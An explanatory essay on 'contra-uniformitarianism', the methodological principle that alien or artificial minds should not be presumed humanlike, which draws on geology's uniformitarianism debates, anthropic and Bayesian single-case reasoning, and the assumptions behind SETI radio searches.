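# Contra-uniformitarianism: the case against assuming that alien or artificial minds resemble human minds

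## What does contra-uniformitarianism claim, and what does it leave open?

Contra-uniformitarianism is the principle that we should not assume other minds resemble human minds. It covers intelligence that may have evolved on other planets and artificial intelligence. Someone who accepts the principle can still conclude that a particular alien or machine would be very like us, but needs evidence first. The term is rare and has no established literature. Most of the relevant arguments appear in writing on anthropomorphism, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), evolution and the testing of AI systems.

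The uniformity assumption is the assumption that other minds resemble human minds in some stated respect. For example, someone might argue that other intelligent beings, if there are any, will count and build radios as people do, because arithmetic is the same everywhere and radio waves travel well between stars. Physicists have a great deal of evidence that radio waves behave the same way around other stars as they do here. But all the evidence that the inhabitants of a planet there would discover radio waves, think of using them for messages and care to send any comes from one species. The conclusion may well be right, but anyone who moves from the physics to the inhabitants without further evidence is making the uniformity assumption.

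### The geological model

Uniformitarianism is a term from geology. Charles Lyell argued in *Principles of Geology* (first volume 1830) that geologists should explain the past by the kinds of process they can see at work today, such as erosion and volcanic eruption. William Whewell called Lyell's school "Uniformitarians" in 1832. According to Romano (2015), in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*, Whewell meant a specific part of Lyell's hypothesis, and later writers extended the term to Lyell's whole system. Russell, Renn and Zalasiewicz (2025), in *Discorditarianism*, consider the usual modern summary, that the present is the key to the past, too reductive.

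In 1965 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould divided the meanings of "uniformitarianism" into two, a division that Dresow (2026) sets out and then complicates in *Lyell, interrupted*. Methodological uniformitarianism is the working assumption that the laws of nature hold at all times and in all places. Substantive uniformitarianism is the testable theory that the Earth's rates of geological change, or its material conditions, have stayed the same. A geologist studying a river gorge has to assume that water wore away rock by the same physics in the past as now, or the gorge would be evidence of nothing. Whether the river always cut at today's rate is a separate question. A great flood might have cut most of the gorge in a week, and the gravel might contain evidence of it.

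Gould later accused Lyell of using a rhetorical trick to get geologists to accept a doubtful claim about rates, by giving it the same name, "uniformity", as a claim about method that they all accepted. Dresow thinks this underestimates Lyell's readers, and the quotations in the essay support that view. Adam Sedgwick told the Geological Society in 1831 that Lyell had confused the unchanging laws of matter with the changeable results of their combinations. Sedgwick said that assuming nature had never combined its elements in ways we have not witnessed would limit nature by "the poverty of our own knowledge". Roderick Murchison, a friend of Lyell's, agreed that the laws were constant but still held that the Earth's crust showed past causes much more intense than any people have seen.

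Sedgwick's objection applies to minds almost unchanged. One can hold that the laws of nature are the same everywhere and still deny that minds are, because a mind, like a gorge cut by running water, results from those laws and a particular history. T. H. Huxley gave a good illustration in 1869. A clock's pendulum swings with perfect regularity, but someone could rig the striking hammer to set off gunpowder at irregular intervals and never twice with the same force. The clock's workings would still be regular, but nobody would guess these effects from watching the pendulum.

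A contra-uniformitarian about minds fully accepts the methodological half of Gould's distinction, because without constant laws we could not reason about distant minds at all, but does not assume the substantive half as applied to minds. The analogy with geology is weak in one respect, since Murchison could point to rocks and nobody can yet point to an alien mind. Evidence about aliens therefore has to be indirect, and there may be very little of it for long periods.

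### Possibility, method and prediction

Three claims are easy to run together here.

1. **Possibility:** other minds may differ from human minds.
2. **Method:** anyone who says that another mind resembles a human mind needs evidence for it.
3. **Prediction:** other minds will differ from human minds.

Contra-uniformitarianism is the methodological claim that we shouldn't assume alien or artificial minds resemble ours. This says more than that minds unlike ours are possible, which hardly anyone denies. But it doesn't predict that such minds will differ from ours, and anyone who does predict this has the same burden of proof as someone who predicts likeness. If biologists showed that evolution nearly always leads intelligent animals to count, a contra-uniformitarian would accept that aliens probably count, and could do so without changing position. The same finding would be evidence against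 the prediction that alien minds differ from ours.

Writers do move between these claims. *Humans in Funny Suits* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay about the humanlike aliens of film and television, is mostly a warning about method. But it also includes a prediction, that a truly alien species should differ from us more than insects do, since we at least share DNA and proteins with insects. The argument is that common descent is one great source of likeness among living things on Earth, and aliens would presumably not share our ancestry. But separate lineages can also arrive at similar solutions because they face similar problems, which biologists call convergence, and how far convergence reaches is an empirical question. The essay also says that a sense of humour is not universal among all possible minds, which could be true even if every mind that actually evolves has one.

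The Copernican principle, the presumption that our position is not special unless there is evidence that it is, does not imply that other minds resemble ours. Cirkovic (2016), in *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind*, prefers to speak of typicality, and gives the example that we should expect life on Earth to have evolved at about the average pace for the Galaxy, barring specific reasons to the contrary. But a typical member of a very varied population may resemble few of the others. An ordinary beetle is a fair representative of animal species, because a large share of them are beetles, but it is a poor guide to whales. So we can't infer how varied minds are just by presuming that we are typical. What one known case can support statistically is a further problem.

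The Victorian belief in an advanced civilisation on Mars shows how the principle can mislead. Astronomers of the time had a theory of planet formation that made Mars older than the Earth. Martians should therefore have had more time to develop technology, so people interpreted the supposed canals as planet-wide engineering. Cirkovic blames the mistake on the theory of planet formation and considers the rest of the reasoning fair, since even now nobody has a convincing alternative model of how technology develops over time. A contra-uniformitarian would object that the lack of another model is not evidence that Martians would have followed ours.

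### Alike in what respect?

"Does it have a mind like ours?" is too coarse a question to answer. Minds can resemble each other in at least five respects:

- abilities, or what a mind can do;
- inner workings, the processes by which it does it;
- concepts, meaning how it divides up the world;
- goals, or what it tries to bring about;
- experience, if there is anything it is like to be that mind.

Two minds can be alike in one of these respects without being alike in the others. A pocket calculator matches a bookkeeper at addition but works quite differently. Two chess players can be equally strong and see the board in the same terms while wanting opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky offers a more striking example in natural selection, which produces eyes and wings, machines as intricate as anything an engineer designs, yet has no emotions or anything analogous to them. Natural selection may not count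 as a mind, but the example still weakens the idea that whatever can build complex machines must feel something while building them.

An artificial intelligence built by aliens could combine intelligence, goals and experience in a way no human does. The Nautilus article *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien* describes such a system as one that might be far more intelligent than us and have goals that conflict with those of biological life. Its title suggests that the system may also have no experience.

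In people, the five mostly occur together, so the coarse question rarely causes trouble in daily life. We can safely suppose that a stranger who can do long division also gets bored and dislikes pain. Yudkowsky gives a biological reason for this. In a sexually reproducing species, each child builds its complex organs from two parents' genes, and the parts would not fit together if everybody had a different design. Humans therefore share most of their mental machinery. But this argument applies only within a breeding population, and aliens and computer programs are outside ours.

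Separating these respects makes it easier to tell two errors apart. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to something without adequate evidence that it has them, as when someone hears a machine produce a fluent apology and concludes that it feels regret. Anthropocentrism is treating the human case as the standard by which other minds are defined or judged. It can lead someone to make the opposite mistake and deny that a machine can do arithmetic because it does not do it the way people do. The first person infers experience from ability, and the second infers a lack of ability from a difference in inner workings, but neither has evidence for the inference.

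### Why people assume likeness

Yudkowsky explains the habit by looking at how people predict one another. A human brain is one of the most complicated physical systems anyone deals with, and nobody predicts a friend's behaviour by working through the neurons. People instead use their own brains, which are systems of the same type. To guess what an angry friend will do, you make your own mind imitate the friend's anger and beliefs, and see what it inclines you to do. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference". On this account, it evolved because the only minds our ancestors had to model in detail were other human minds, which worked like their own.

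The shortcut should fail where the other mind is built differently from ours. You can read that a creature grew up in a universe with four dimensions of space, but you can't rearrange your visual cortex to see as it does. Nor can you make yourself feel an emotion that humans lack. In a discussion of the supposedly emotionless Vulcans of *Star Trek*, one reader of the essay remarked that it is easier to imagine a human with a feature missing than with one added. We would expect roughly that if people imagine aliens by modifying their picture of themselves.

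The habit is hard to catch because it doesn't feel like an inference. Yudkowsky's example is the old illustrations in which monsters from space carry off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive, and this seemed to them a property of the women themselves, so they assumed the monster would notice it too, without considering how an alien would choose a mate. A television alien that loses its temper and scowls like a human is another example of the same mistake.

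Yudkowsky supports this explanation with evolutionary reasoning and examples, not experiments. Philosophers and psychologists call the general idea simulation theory, and some of them prefer a rival account in which people understand others through learned generalisations about behaviour. But generalisations learned from humans would carry the same risk of assuming that other minds are like ours. The explanation gives us reason to discount a strong intuition that aliens must have jokes, since people would assume likeness whether or not it was there, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

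### Is the warning any use?

An early commenter on the essay called a general warning against assuming that aliens are like us "very weak advice". The commenter argued that telling people they might be biased is nearly useless, because they can only become less certain about everything. Warning them about their judgement when drunk is much better, because they can then trust it less when drunk and more when sober. It would therefore help more to say in which situations, or about which features, people are most likely to go wrong.

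The commenter was probably the economist Robin Hanson. The replies also include a remark that economists usually hear the opposite complaint, that their models contain too little of human society. Hanson makes much the same remark in his essay *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

This criticism of the general warning seems right, but it has much less force against the principle applied to one aspect of a mind at a time. Suppose astronomers picked up a radio signal that stepped through the prime numbers, and had ruled out a natural or human source. They could be confident about one ability, since something out there can build a transmitter or has inherited one. They would have decent evidence about one concept, because whatever designed the signal had something that works like our idea of number. They would know less about goals, since the signal might be a greeting or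 a navigation beacon never meant for us. They would know next to nothing about the sender's inner workings and experience. Applied this way, the principle helps the astronomers identify which guesses to distrust, instead of making them less certain about everything.

Yudkowsky's account of empathic inference also provides something like the commenter's drunkenness test. The danger is greatest when judges have only their own reactions to go on, such as what seems funny, threatening, beautiful or worth wanting, and much smaller when they are calculating how strong a transmitter must be to reach the Earth.

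Hanson's essay offers a way to prioritize the remaining doubts. Hanson writes that every workable model leaves things out and makes false assumptions, so the question in each context is which of these "would most mislead us". Astronomers who wrongly assume that aliens count in tens can correct the mistake as soon as they look closely at a message. But if they announce our presence because they wrongly assume that aliens who can hear us must also wish us well, they may not get the chance to correct that mistake.

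The complaint keeps some force when we have no evidence about whether other minds resemble ours in a given respect. A contra-uniformitarian can then say that nobody is justified in being confident that they do, but the principle doesn't provide a probability of resemblance. Estimating one requires working out how much weight the human example deserves on its own.

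## How much can one known example tell us about other minds?

One example is sometimes enough to support a general claim. Marie Curie processed tons of uranium ore residue to obtain a few decigrams of radium, and her 1903 dissertation contains only a few sentences on the crystals of radium chloride, which looked just like those of barium chloride. Ten years later, Ernest Rutherford wrote in a survey that radium salts in general crystallise in the same form as barium salts, though chemists had seen only tiny amounts of them. Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that this step was safe because of what chemists already knew about crystals, not because of a general rule of logic. They knew that samples of one substance normally share a crystal system, defined by the lengths and angles of the crystal's axes. They also knew not to generalise about exact shape. Table salt, for example,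 usually forms cubes but can form octahedra when urea is present.

People also generalise from one case about minds. *Induction on a Single Case* (2004), a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, defends our belief that other people have sensations, although each of us directly experiences only our own. It argues that other people resemble us on the inside, as X-rays confirm, and that inferences of this pattern mostly turn out right. This seems a good argument about other humans, but we have no comparable evidence about aliens. We also don't know which features all minds share, as all crystals of a mineral share a crystal system, and which vary, as the shapes of individual crystals do. Without that background knowledge, we have to ask what a sample of one can tell us statistically, since humanity is the only technological intelligence anyone has observed.

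### How widely do minds vary?

Suppose we can give each intelligent species a numerical score for some mental trait, and that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). We know only the human score, x. We don't know the distribution's mean or its standard deviation, t, which measures how much species differ from one another. Since we have no idea where the mean lies, we start by treating every value of it as equally likely (a flat prior). We can then work out a range for the score of the next species we meet.

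1. The human score differs from the mean by a random amount with standard deviation t. Given the flat prior, we can turn this round: the mean lies somewhere around x, with standard deviation t.
2. The next species differs from the mean by another random amount, independent of the first and also with standard deviation t.
3. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent amounts add up. The next species is therefore spread around x with variance t² + t² = 2t², or a standard deviation of √2 × t, about 1.41t.
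4. A normal distribution has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and 1.96 × 1.41t is about 2.8t. So there is a 95% chance that the next species scores within x plus or minus 2.8t.

If humans score 100 and t, the spread of scores across species, is 2, the next species will probably score between 94 and 106. If t is 30, the range is 16 to 184. The human score doesn't help us choose between these values of t. A narrow bell curve and a wide one both have an area of 1, so if we slide either along the whole scale, giving each position equal weight, it contributes the same total at the human score. That score is therefore equally probable whatever t is, and it shouldn't change our opinion of t. But t is what people disagree about when they argue over whether alien minds would be like ours. A second species would help a great deal, because the gap between two scores is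 direct evidence of the spread.

This result depends on our knowing nothing about the mean. We can learn more from a single observation when rival theories predict where the values should fall. In *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?*, Kipping (2026) used the fact that 29% of the Earth's surface is land to compare four models, in which observers are more likely to arise on planets with more land, with more ocean, with an even mix, or regardless of the proportions. The even-mix model did best, but it beat the ocean model by a factor of only 1.17. The widest gap between any two models was a factor of under 3, and Kipping required 10 for strong evidence. The Earth is strong evidence against more extreme models, such as one in which half of all inhabited planets are at least 82% land. To get strong evidence for the even-mix model over the ocean model, astronomers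 would need about 15 inhabited planets, counting ours, even if every one had the Earth's land fraction. Nobody has theories of alien memory or alien humour that are nearly definite enough to test this way, so for minds the flat prior is closer to what we actually know.

### Traits we were bound to find in ourselves

Other traits are either present or absent. Let p be the fraction of intelligent species that have some such trait, and suppose we start by thinking every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, so we expect p to be 1/2. Someone then picks an intelligent species at random, and it has the trait. For a given p, the probability of this is p, so by Bayes' theorem we multiply our starting distribution by p and rescale it to total 1, which gives a density of 2p. The new expected value of p is the integral of p × 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3, up from 1/2.

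If only species with the trait can ask the question, anyone who asks will find the trait in their own species with probability 1, whether p is large or tiny. Multiplying the starting distribution by 1 leaves it unchanged, so the expected value of p stays at 1/2.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because an observer could only have noticed some of the cases. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) illustrates this with an urn of red and white balls. If someone draws one ball at random and it is white, we have some reason to think that white balls are common. But suppose we were asleep while someone drew an unknown number of balls, and they woke us only when a white one appeared. We would then see a white ball even if the urn contained only one. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) applies the same reasoning to life, since we would find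 ourselves on a planet with intelligent life even if there were only one.

The human example is better evidence about some traits than others. A species that wonders whether aliens resemble it must have some curiosity and some way of thinking about other minds, so we would find both in ourselves even if only one intelligent species in a billion had them. Curiosity is therefore one of the traits on which our own case is least informative, though it is also one that people most want to know about in aliens. A species that never laughed could presumably still ask the question, so the human example is some evidence about laughter. But it raises the probability that another intelligent species laughs only from 1/2 to 2/3, and only if we can treat humanity as a random pick from the intelligent species.

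The starting assumptions can matter much more than the evidence. Balbi and Lingam calculated what life on Earth implies about the chance that life arises on a habitable planet, assuming the Galaxy has 10,000 such planets. With a prior that spreads belief evenly over all values of this chance, they could be 95% confident that it was at least 4.9%, but the prior implied this before they considered the Earth. With a pessimistic prior, the 95% lower bound was about 4 in a million billion. The evidence had more effect on a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude, because it rules out chances so small that even 10,000 planets would probably have produced no life. With that prior, the lower bound was about 1 in 20,000.

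A second, independent example would escape the selection effect. Spiegel and Turner (2011) point out in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but life did not have to begin there twice. A mind that evolved separately from ours, and that our existence did not depend on, would also escape the effect. Some animals on Earth may come close to meeting these conditions.

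### Why the Earth may be an unusual inhabited planet

Imagine ten inhabited planets. Nine have a billion observers each, and the tenth has 91 billion. A planet picked at random has a 90% chance of being one of the nine ordinary ones. But 91 billion of the 100 billion observers live on the tenth planet, so an observer picked at random has a 91% chance of living on the unusual one.

Simpson (2015), in *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets*, argues that we are probably in this situation. Countries are a familiar parallel, since over 98% of people live in a country larger than the median one. According to Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, the median of 233 states by population was Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, while the median person lived in Pakistan, which ranked sixth with 192 million.

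The same reasoning applies to planets. The chance that a random observer belongs to a given kind of civilisation is proportional to how common that kind is, multiplied by the number of observers each one produces. Simpson assumes that average population density is the same on planets of different sizes, so a planet with twice the radius has four times the surface area and four times the population. Observers therefore tend to live on larger planets than the average inhabited one, and the Earth is probably on the large side. Simpson concludes, with 95% confidence, that another inhabited planet, such as our nearest neighbour, would have a radius less than 1.2 times the Earth's. Smaller animals need less energy and can live in greater numbers, so we should similarly be lighter than most intelligent species. Simpson estimates that the median body mass of intelligent species is 314 kg, about that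 of a polar bear.

A biased sample can tell us more than a fair one if we know the direction of the bias. Simpson gives the example of a die with unknown numbers on its faces. We learn nothing about the other faces from one throw of a fair die. But if we know that the die favours high numbers, we can infer from a single throw that the others are probably lower or not much higher. To say how unusual the Earth is, we also need to know how much inhabited planets vary, and Simpson had to assume a range. For body mass, Simpson based the lower end of that range on the differences between the seven species of great ape. We can be more confident about the direction of the bias, because it requires only that the trait varies and is linked to population.

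Mental traits could also be linked to population size. If species that tolerate crowds of strangers reach larger populations, a random observer probably belongs to an unusually tolerant species, and most alien species would be less tolerant than we are. Simpson doesn't make this claim, and considers the effect of intelligence unclear. Cleverer species might support larger populations, but their members might also live much longer, which would reduce the number of individuals over a given period.

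### Did anyone draw us at random?

All this rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning those you count as relevantly like yourself. Simpson defends it in *Apocalypse Now?* by starting with familiar cases. You probably have a common blood type. If amnesia made you forget where you were born, you would think a populous country more likely than a tiny one. If people had colonised other planets, you would weight those planets by population too. Simpson then asks why the calculation should change if the inhabitants had evolved on those planets independently.

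A good answer is that an amnesiac knows that Slovakia and Pakistan exist and roughly how many people live in each, and has forgotten only which country they live in, whereas we don't know what other planets with observers there are. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, draws a similar distinction, accepting that counting observers works when we know what the world contains and are unsure only where in it we are, but denying that we can use it to choose between theories of what the world contains. The ten imaginary planets are a case of the first kind, because I stipulated their populations, but Simpson wants to learn about real planets that nobody has seen.

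In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) reject the idea that we are a random draw from all intelligent beings. They imagine a theory that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans. If each of us were a random pick from the intelligent beings of the solar system, finding ourselves human would be strong evidence against the theory, and we could dismiss it without looking at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd and call the mistake the "selection fallacy". On their account, nobody selected us, and some beings on Earth noticed that they existed, called themselves humans and counted how many there were. They add that it would plainly be wrong to treat the fact that both of them are human as two independent draws.

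Simpson replies that anyone can gather evidence in a few minutes that they are typical, by comparing their blood type, hair colour and country of birth with the world's population. But this comparison shows only that a person is fairly typical of humans, and Hartle and Srednicki were asking about a class that includes beings we have never observed.

The assumption also leads to implausible conclusions if we apply it without restriction. Lacki points out that if most conscious beings lived in the sea or had a biology not based on carbon, a random observer would be unlikely to be human. So we could conclude that most minds are humanlike without any evidence about other minds. We could even conclude that there is only one mind. Suppose you give a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being. If the roughly 100 billion people born so far were all conscious,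 the chance that a random one of them would be you is 1 in 100 billion, whereas under solipsism it is 1. Bayes' theorem then raises the probability of solipsism from one in a billion to about 99%.

Olum argues in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that anthropic reasoning predicts we belong to a civilisation that has filled its galaxy, and this prediction seems to have failed. Such a civilisation might have a billion times as many members as ours, so even if only a tenth of civilisations were like that, all but about one observer in a hundred million would belong to one. *Typicality, Freak Observers and the Anthropic Principle of Existence* (2007) makes a related objection about body size. Smaller intelligent beings could live on the Earth in greater numbers, so we should expect to be smaller than we are. This objection is weaker because nobody knows whether much smaller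 animals could be as intelligent.

One response is to treat humanity as a random civilisation instead of treating each of us as a random individual. In the example of the ten planets, we would then have a 90% chance of being on an ordinary one, and Simpson's bias would disappear. Olum doubts this approach. Suppose a letter invites you to join an experiment with as many groups of 10 people as groups of 1,000. You should expect to be in a large group, and discussing it with the rest of your group wouldn't change that. This reasoning is right for the letter, but in that case an experimenter actually assigned people to groups.

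Anyone who treats us as a random sample must say what we are a sample of. Simpson thinks the choice of reference class is harmless, because a person can use the number of Scots born further south than they were to estimate the number born further north, or do the same for Europeans, and each estimate is reasonable for its own class. But we already know who counts as a Scot, whereas which beings count as observers is part of what is in dispute. People have used separate Copernican arguments to settle which of those beings are conscious.

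Simpson's conclusion about the Earth therefore depends on the sampling assumption. The arithmetic is still a problem for the argument that aliens must be like us because we are typical, since typical observers can belong to very untypical species.

### Copernicus on both sides

von Hegner (2024), in *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle*, uses the principle to argue for likeness. People often object that we would be putting the Earth at the centre of things if we took its life as a guide to life elsewhere. For von Hegner it is the other way round, because if life elsewhere is different, then ours is special. Suppose that life has arisen on 100 million worlds in four basic forms, which occupy 80, 10, 6 and 4 million of them. A world picked at random has an 80% chance of having the commonest form, so we should presume that ours does. (von Hegner is writing about biochemistry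 and microbes, but one could say the same of minds.)

The 80% comes entirely from the invented numbers. If a hundred forms shared the worlds almost equally, the most common would occupy little more than 1% of them, and life on Earth would probably belong to some other form. As Heller and Armstrong (2014) explain in *Superhabitable Worlds*, we can say which category a random item probably comes from if we know how many items each category contains, but astronomers who expect inhabited planets to be like the Earth reason in the opposite direction, from one item to the sizes of the categories. Nobody picked that item at random, either. Christiaan Huygens reasoned this way in 1698, when he argued from the Copernican view that the Earth is a planet like the others. He concluded that the other planets probably had inhabitants much like us in form, and liquids that served them as water.

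The Copernican principle can be used to argue against assuming that other minds resemble ours. On this reading, the human mind is one of many possible minds, as the Earth is one of many planets, and so is not the model for the rest. Lacki describes the weaker Copernican principles in roughly these terms. To predict that alien minds differ from ours, we would also need to know that other kinds of mind have arisen and that they are not rare exceptions. An earlier paper, *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016), sets out an even more modest version, on which the processes that produced us have some chance of happening independently elsewhere. That version doesn't require a random draw, but it is compatible with a chance of 1 in 100 and with one far smaller than 1 in a trillion.

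So someone who uses the Copernican principle to argue that aliens are like us needs two premises, that humanity is roughly a random pick from intelligent species and that most of those species are much alike. Someone who uses it to argue that aliens are different needs either the premise that intelligent species vary a great deal or Simpson's premises, that we are random observers and that the trait in question affects population. In terms of the bell curve, the first person assumes that t is small, and the second usually assumes that it is large.

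## Where has the search for extraterrestrial intelligence assumed minds like ours?

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have to choose where to point a telescope and what frequency to tune it to before anyone knows how much minds vary. Each choice relies on an assumption about whoever might be sending a signal. *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (Cocconi and Morrison, 1959), the short paper by two Cornell physicists that began the modern search, makes most of these assumptions openly.

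### The 1959 argument

Cocconi and Morrison admitted that no theory gave reliable odds of planets forming, life beginning or scientific societies evolving. Their only evidence was our own surroundings, where they counted two planets with life, the Earth and "very probably Mars". They argued that we can't deny that some scientific societies might last as long as geological ages, and concluded from this that civilisations far more advanced than ours exist near some star like the Sun. That doesn't follow, because being unable to rule something out isn't evidence that it has happened.

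The physicists Cocconi and Morrison then attributed motives to such beings, who would see the Sun as a likely home for a new society and would long have expected science to develop here. "We shall assume", they wrote, that these beings set up a channel long ago and are waiting patiently for our answer. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption, because they chose the channel by asking what a considerate sender would do for a beginner. Such a sender would use electromagnetic waves, which cross the Galaxy well, at frequencies that pass through a planet's atmosphere and don't require enormous power or complicated equipment. That left a radio band from about 1 to 10,000 megahertz. Morrison recalled twenty years later in the magazine Cosmic Search that neither of them had known the rudiments of radio astronomy, and that they settled on this band after a few weeks of reading. So they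 weren't just recommending the instrument they happened to use, but radio is the rational choice only if the sender wants beginners to hear.

The radio band is too wide to search blindly, so Cocconi and Morrison looked for a frequency that both sides would pick without consulting each other. Game theorists call this a Schelling point. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place may both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Cocconi and Morrison proposed 1,420 megahertz (a wavelength of 21 cm), the frequency at which hydrogen gives off radio waves. The astronomer Wright (2017) points out in *Doing SETI Better by Understanding Ourselves* that finding a Schelling point means working out what we must have in common with the other species. Hydrogen emits at 1,420 megahertz everywhere, but whether that makes it the obvious choice depends on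 who is choosing. Even human experts don't always agree. The Soviet radio astronomer Kardashev (1985), in *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations*, gave about 21 cm as the best wavelength for a transmitter that sends in all directions, but about 1.5 mm for a narrow beam.

Cocconi and Morrison expected a message sent in pulses, very roughly one a second, that would run for years and then repeat. They thought it might include a series of prime numbers or simple sums to show that it was artificial. (Whether aliens would share our mathematics is a large, separate question.) Earlier listeners had also expected a familiar code. According to Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, Tesla, Edison and Marconi all thought they had picked up radio signals from Mars, and Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. They were listening at a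 few kilohertz, and radio waves at those frequencies can't get through the Earth's ionosphere.

Frank Drake carried out the first search in 1960, at a wavelength close to 21 cm. He pointed an 85-foot dish in West Virginia at two Sun-like stars and found nothing (Charbonneau 2024, *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*).

### From life to transmitters

The following year Drake presented an equation for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that we could detect, N:

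N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first four terms are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. The other three involve assumptions about minds. fi is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligent life, fc is the fraction of civilisations whose technology gives off detectable signs, and L is how long they keep giving off those signs.

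Nobody has data on fi, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligent life. Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, suggests using the solar system as an example, which gives one planet in nine (counting Pluto), or about 10%. But only planets with life should be counted, and the only one we know of has intelligent life, so the same method gives 100%. That figure is worthless because of a selection effect, since any intelligent observers would find intelligent life on their own planet.

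The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson thought the true figure was close to zero. In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*, Simpson (1964) multiplied four probabilities: that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that it evolves in a predictable way, and that it leads to humanoids. He called the first fair, the second much lower but appreciable, the third exceedingly small and the fourth almost negligible. By "humanoid" he meant a being with intelligence comparable to ours in quantity and quality, so that we could communicate with it, whatever it looked like. But when he argued that humanoids must be rare, he used a much stricter condition than this definition, the chance of "duplicating man", which would require another planet to repeat the Earth's history in every essential.

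Carl Sagan used this gap in a 1995 debate with the biologist Ernst Mayr, who had stressed that only one of perhaps 50 billion species on Earth founded a civilisation. Sagan replied, as quoted in Scientific American, that there may be many routes to intelligence, each unlikely, whose combined probability is substantial. If there were ten million routes, each with a one in a billion chance, the total would be about 1%. Nobody knows how many routes there are, or whether intelligence has evolved more than once even on Earth, so Simpson's figure is also a guess.

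In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006) questioned the next term, fc. She argues that our own species doesn't fit the assumption, made by some writers on SETI, that technology arrives once a species is clever enough for it. Durable human technology began to flourish tens of thousands of years after modern humans appeared, probably because a worsening climate and changing social patterns drew some communities into larger, more settled groups. Other groups with the same abilities lived well with very few tools until political circumstances forced them to change. The physicist Paul Davies found it mysterious that Aboriginal Australians, after 40,000 years of isolation, have the same mathematical ability as Europeans when they receive the same education. Denning sees no mystery, because all people share these abilities and put them to different uses. This is good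 evidence that cleverness doesn't automatically produce radio telescopes, but we can't tell from it how often cleverness does lead to them. Denning also allows that the Ice Age may only have triggered something that was going to happen anyway.

Under the heading "Uniformitarianism", Denning also discusses the astronomer Guillermo Lemarchand's estimate of L, a civilisation's communicating lifetime. Lemarchand held that humanity entered a dangerous "technological adolescence" after the Second World War and may grow out of it after the middle of this century. Assuming that we are average, he put the lower limit for L at 150 to 200 years. Denning objects that adolescence is a stage in the life of a human body. Even if every civilisation went through something like it, there would be no reason to measure it in Earth years and ignore how long the aliens live.

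Denning and Marino, in *Thinking about Intelligence in the Universe*, trace much of this kind of reasoning to "assumptions of universal uniformity" that are older than the theory of evolution. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, find a more recent source in nineteenth-century scholars, who ranked societies from primitive to advanced, with Europe at the top. People still apply this ranking to aliens, although social scientists have abandoned it.

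### Wanting to be found

A deliberate signal also requires someone to supply the power. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) estimates that a beacon transmitting in all directions would need about 10¹⁵ watts for the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope to detect it from 1,000 light years away. That is around 50 times humanity's total power use.

Aiming the signal greatly reduces the power it needs. A dish of diameter D concentrates waves of length λ by a factor of about (πD/λ)². For a 100-metre dish at 21 cm this is roughly 2.2 million, so about 450 megawatts would be enough, which a single power station can supply. But the senders would have to pick out the Sun from among millions of stars within that distance. Anyone who listens for beacons from so far away is therefore assuming either that aliens use enormous amounts of power to signal to strangers or that they take a particular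 interest in us.

Long thinks it may be arrogant to suppose that we are interesting to aliens, and adds that they might hide for their own safety. Djorgovski thinks they are very unlikely to announce themselves with mid-twentieth-century Earth technology. Searchers could instead look for unintentional signals, such as radiation from fusion machinery. Long cites an estimate that this radiation might be detectable from about one light year away, but the nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light years away.

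### One likeness in some species

Long also writes that a search for deliberate signals assumes that "any alien species" would share our aspirations, but this is too strong. A radio search can succeed if one species within range transmits, even if a thousand others don't. The search therefore requires only that some species resemble us in one respect.

SETI researchers have defined intelligence by the technology it can produce. The astronomer Jill Tarter, whom Denning quotes, defined it for SETI's purposes as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters". Wright and Oman-Reagan say that people in the field fully understand that such definitions leave out many other forms of intelligence. Tarter's definition combines two terms of the Drake equation, fi (the fraction of life-bearing planets where intelligence evolves) and fc (the fraction of those where it produces detectable signals),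 so the number of highly intelligent species that live in oceans and never build anything no longer matters. The definition also doesn't specify how a mind works, what concepts it has or what it experiences.

Goals are harder to leave out, because a species that can build a transmitter may never want to. The fewer species that want to, the further away the nearest one will be. Suppose the Galaxy has 100,000 technological species and one in a thousand runs a beacon. If those 100 beacons were scattered evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across, the nearest would typically be more than 4,000 light years away. Cocconi and Morrison proposed starting with the closest likely stars, and listed seven within 15 light years. A search of those seven has a fair chance only if beacons are very common. So the defence works well for SETI as a whole, but a particular search may need minds like ours to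 be widespread.

Some researchers also defend the definition on practical grounds. Tarter admits that it carries human biases, but says that nothing can be done about them until we find another example of life. Jacob Haqq-Misra told Universe Today that searches have to begin with the Earth's technology because it is the only example we have, and that even the most exotic ideas start from known physics or contrast with it. Denning accepts much of this, and says that astronomers can make bold guesses about aliens because the search may one day test them, whereas historians and anthropologists can rarely test their guesses this way and have learned to be cautious. But Denning thinks that researchers can usually do something about a bias, however small the step. Cabrol (2016), in *Alien Mindscapes*, likewise wants the search to include life as we do not know it.

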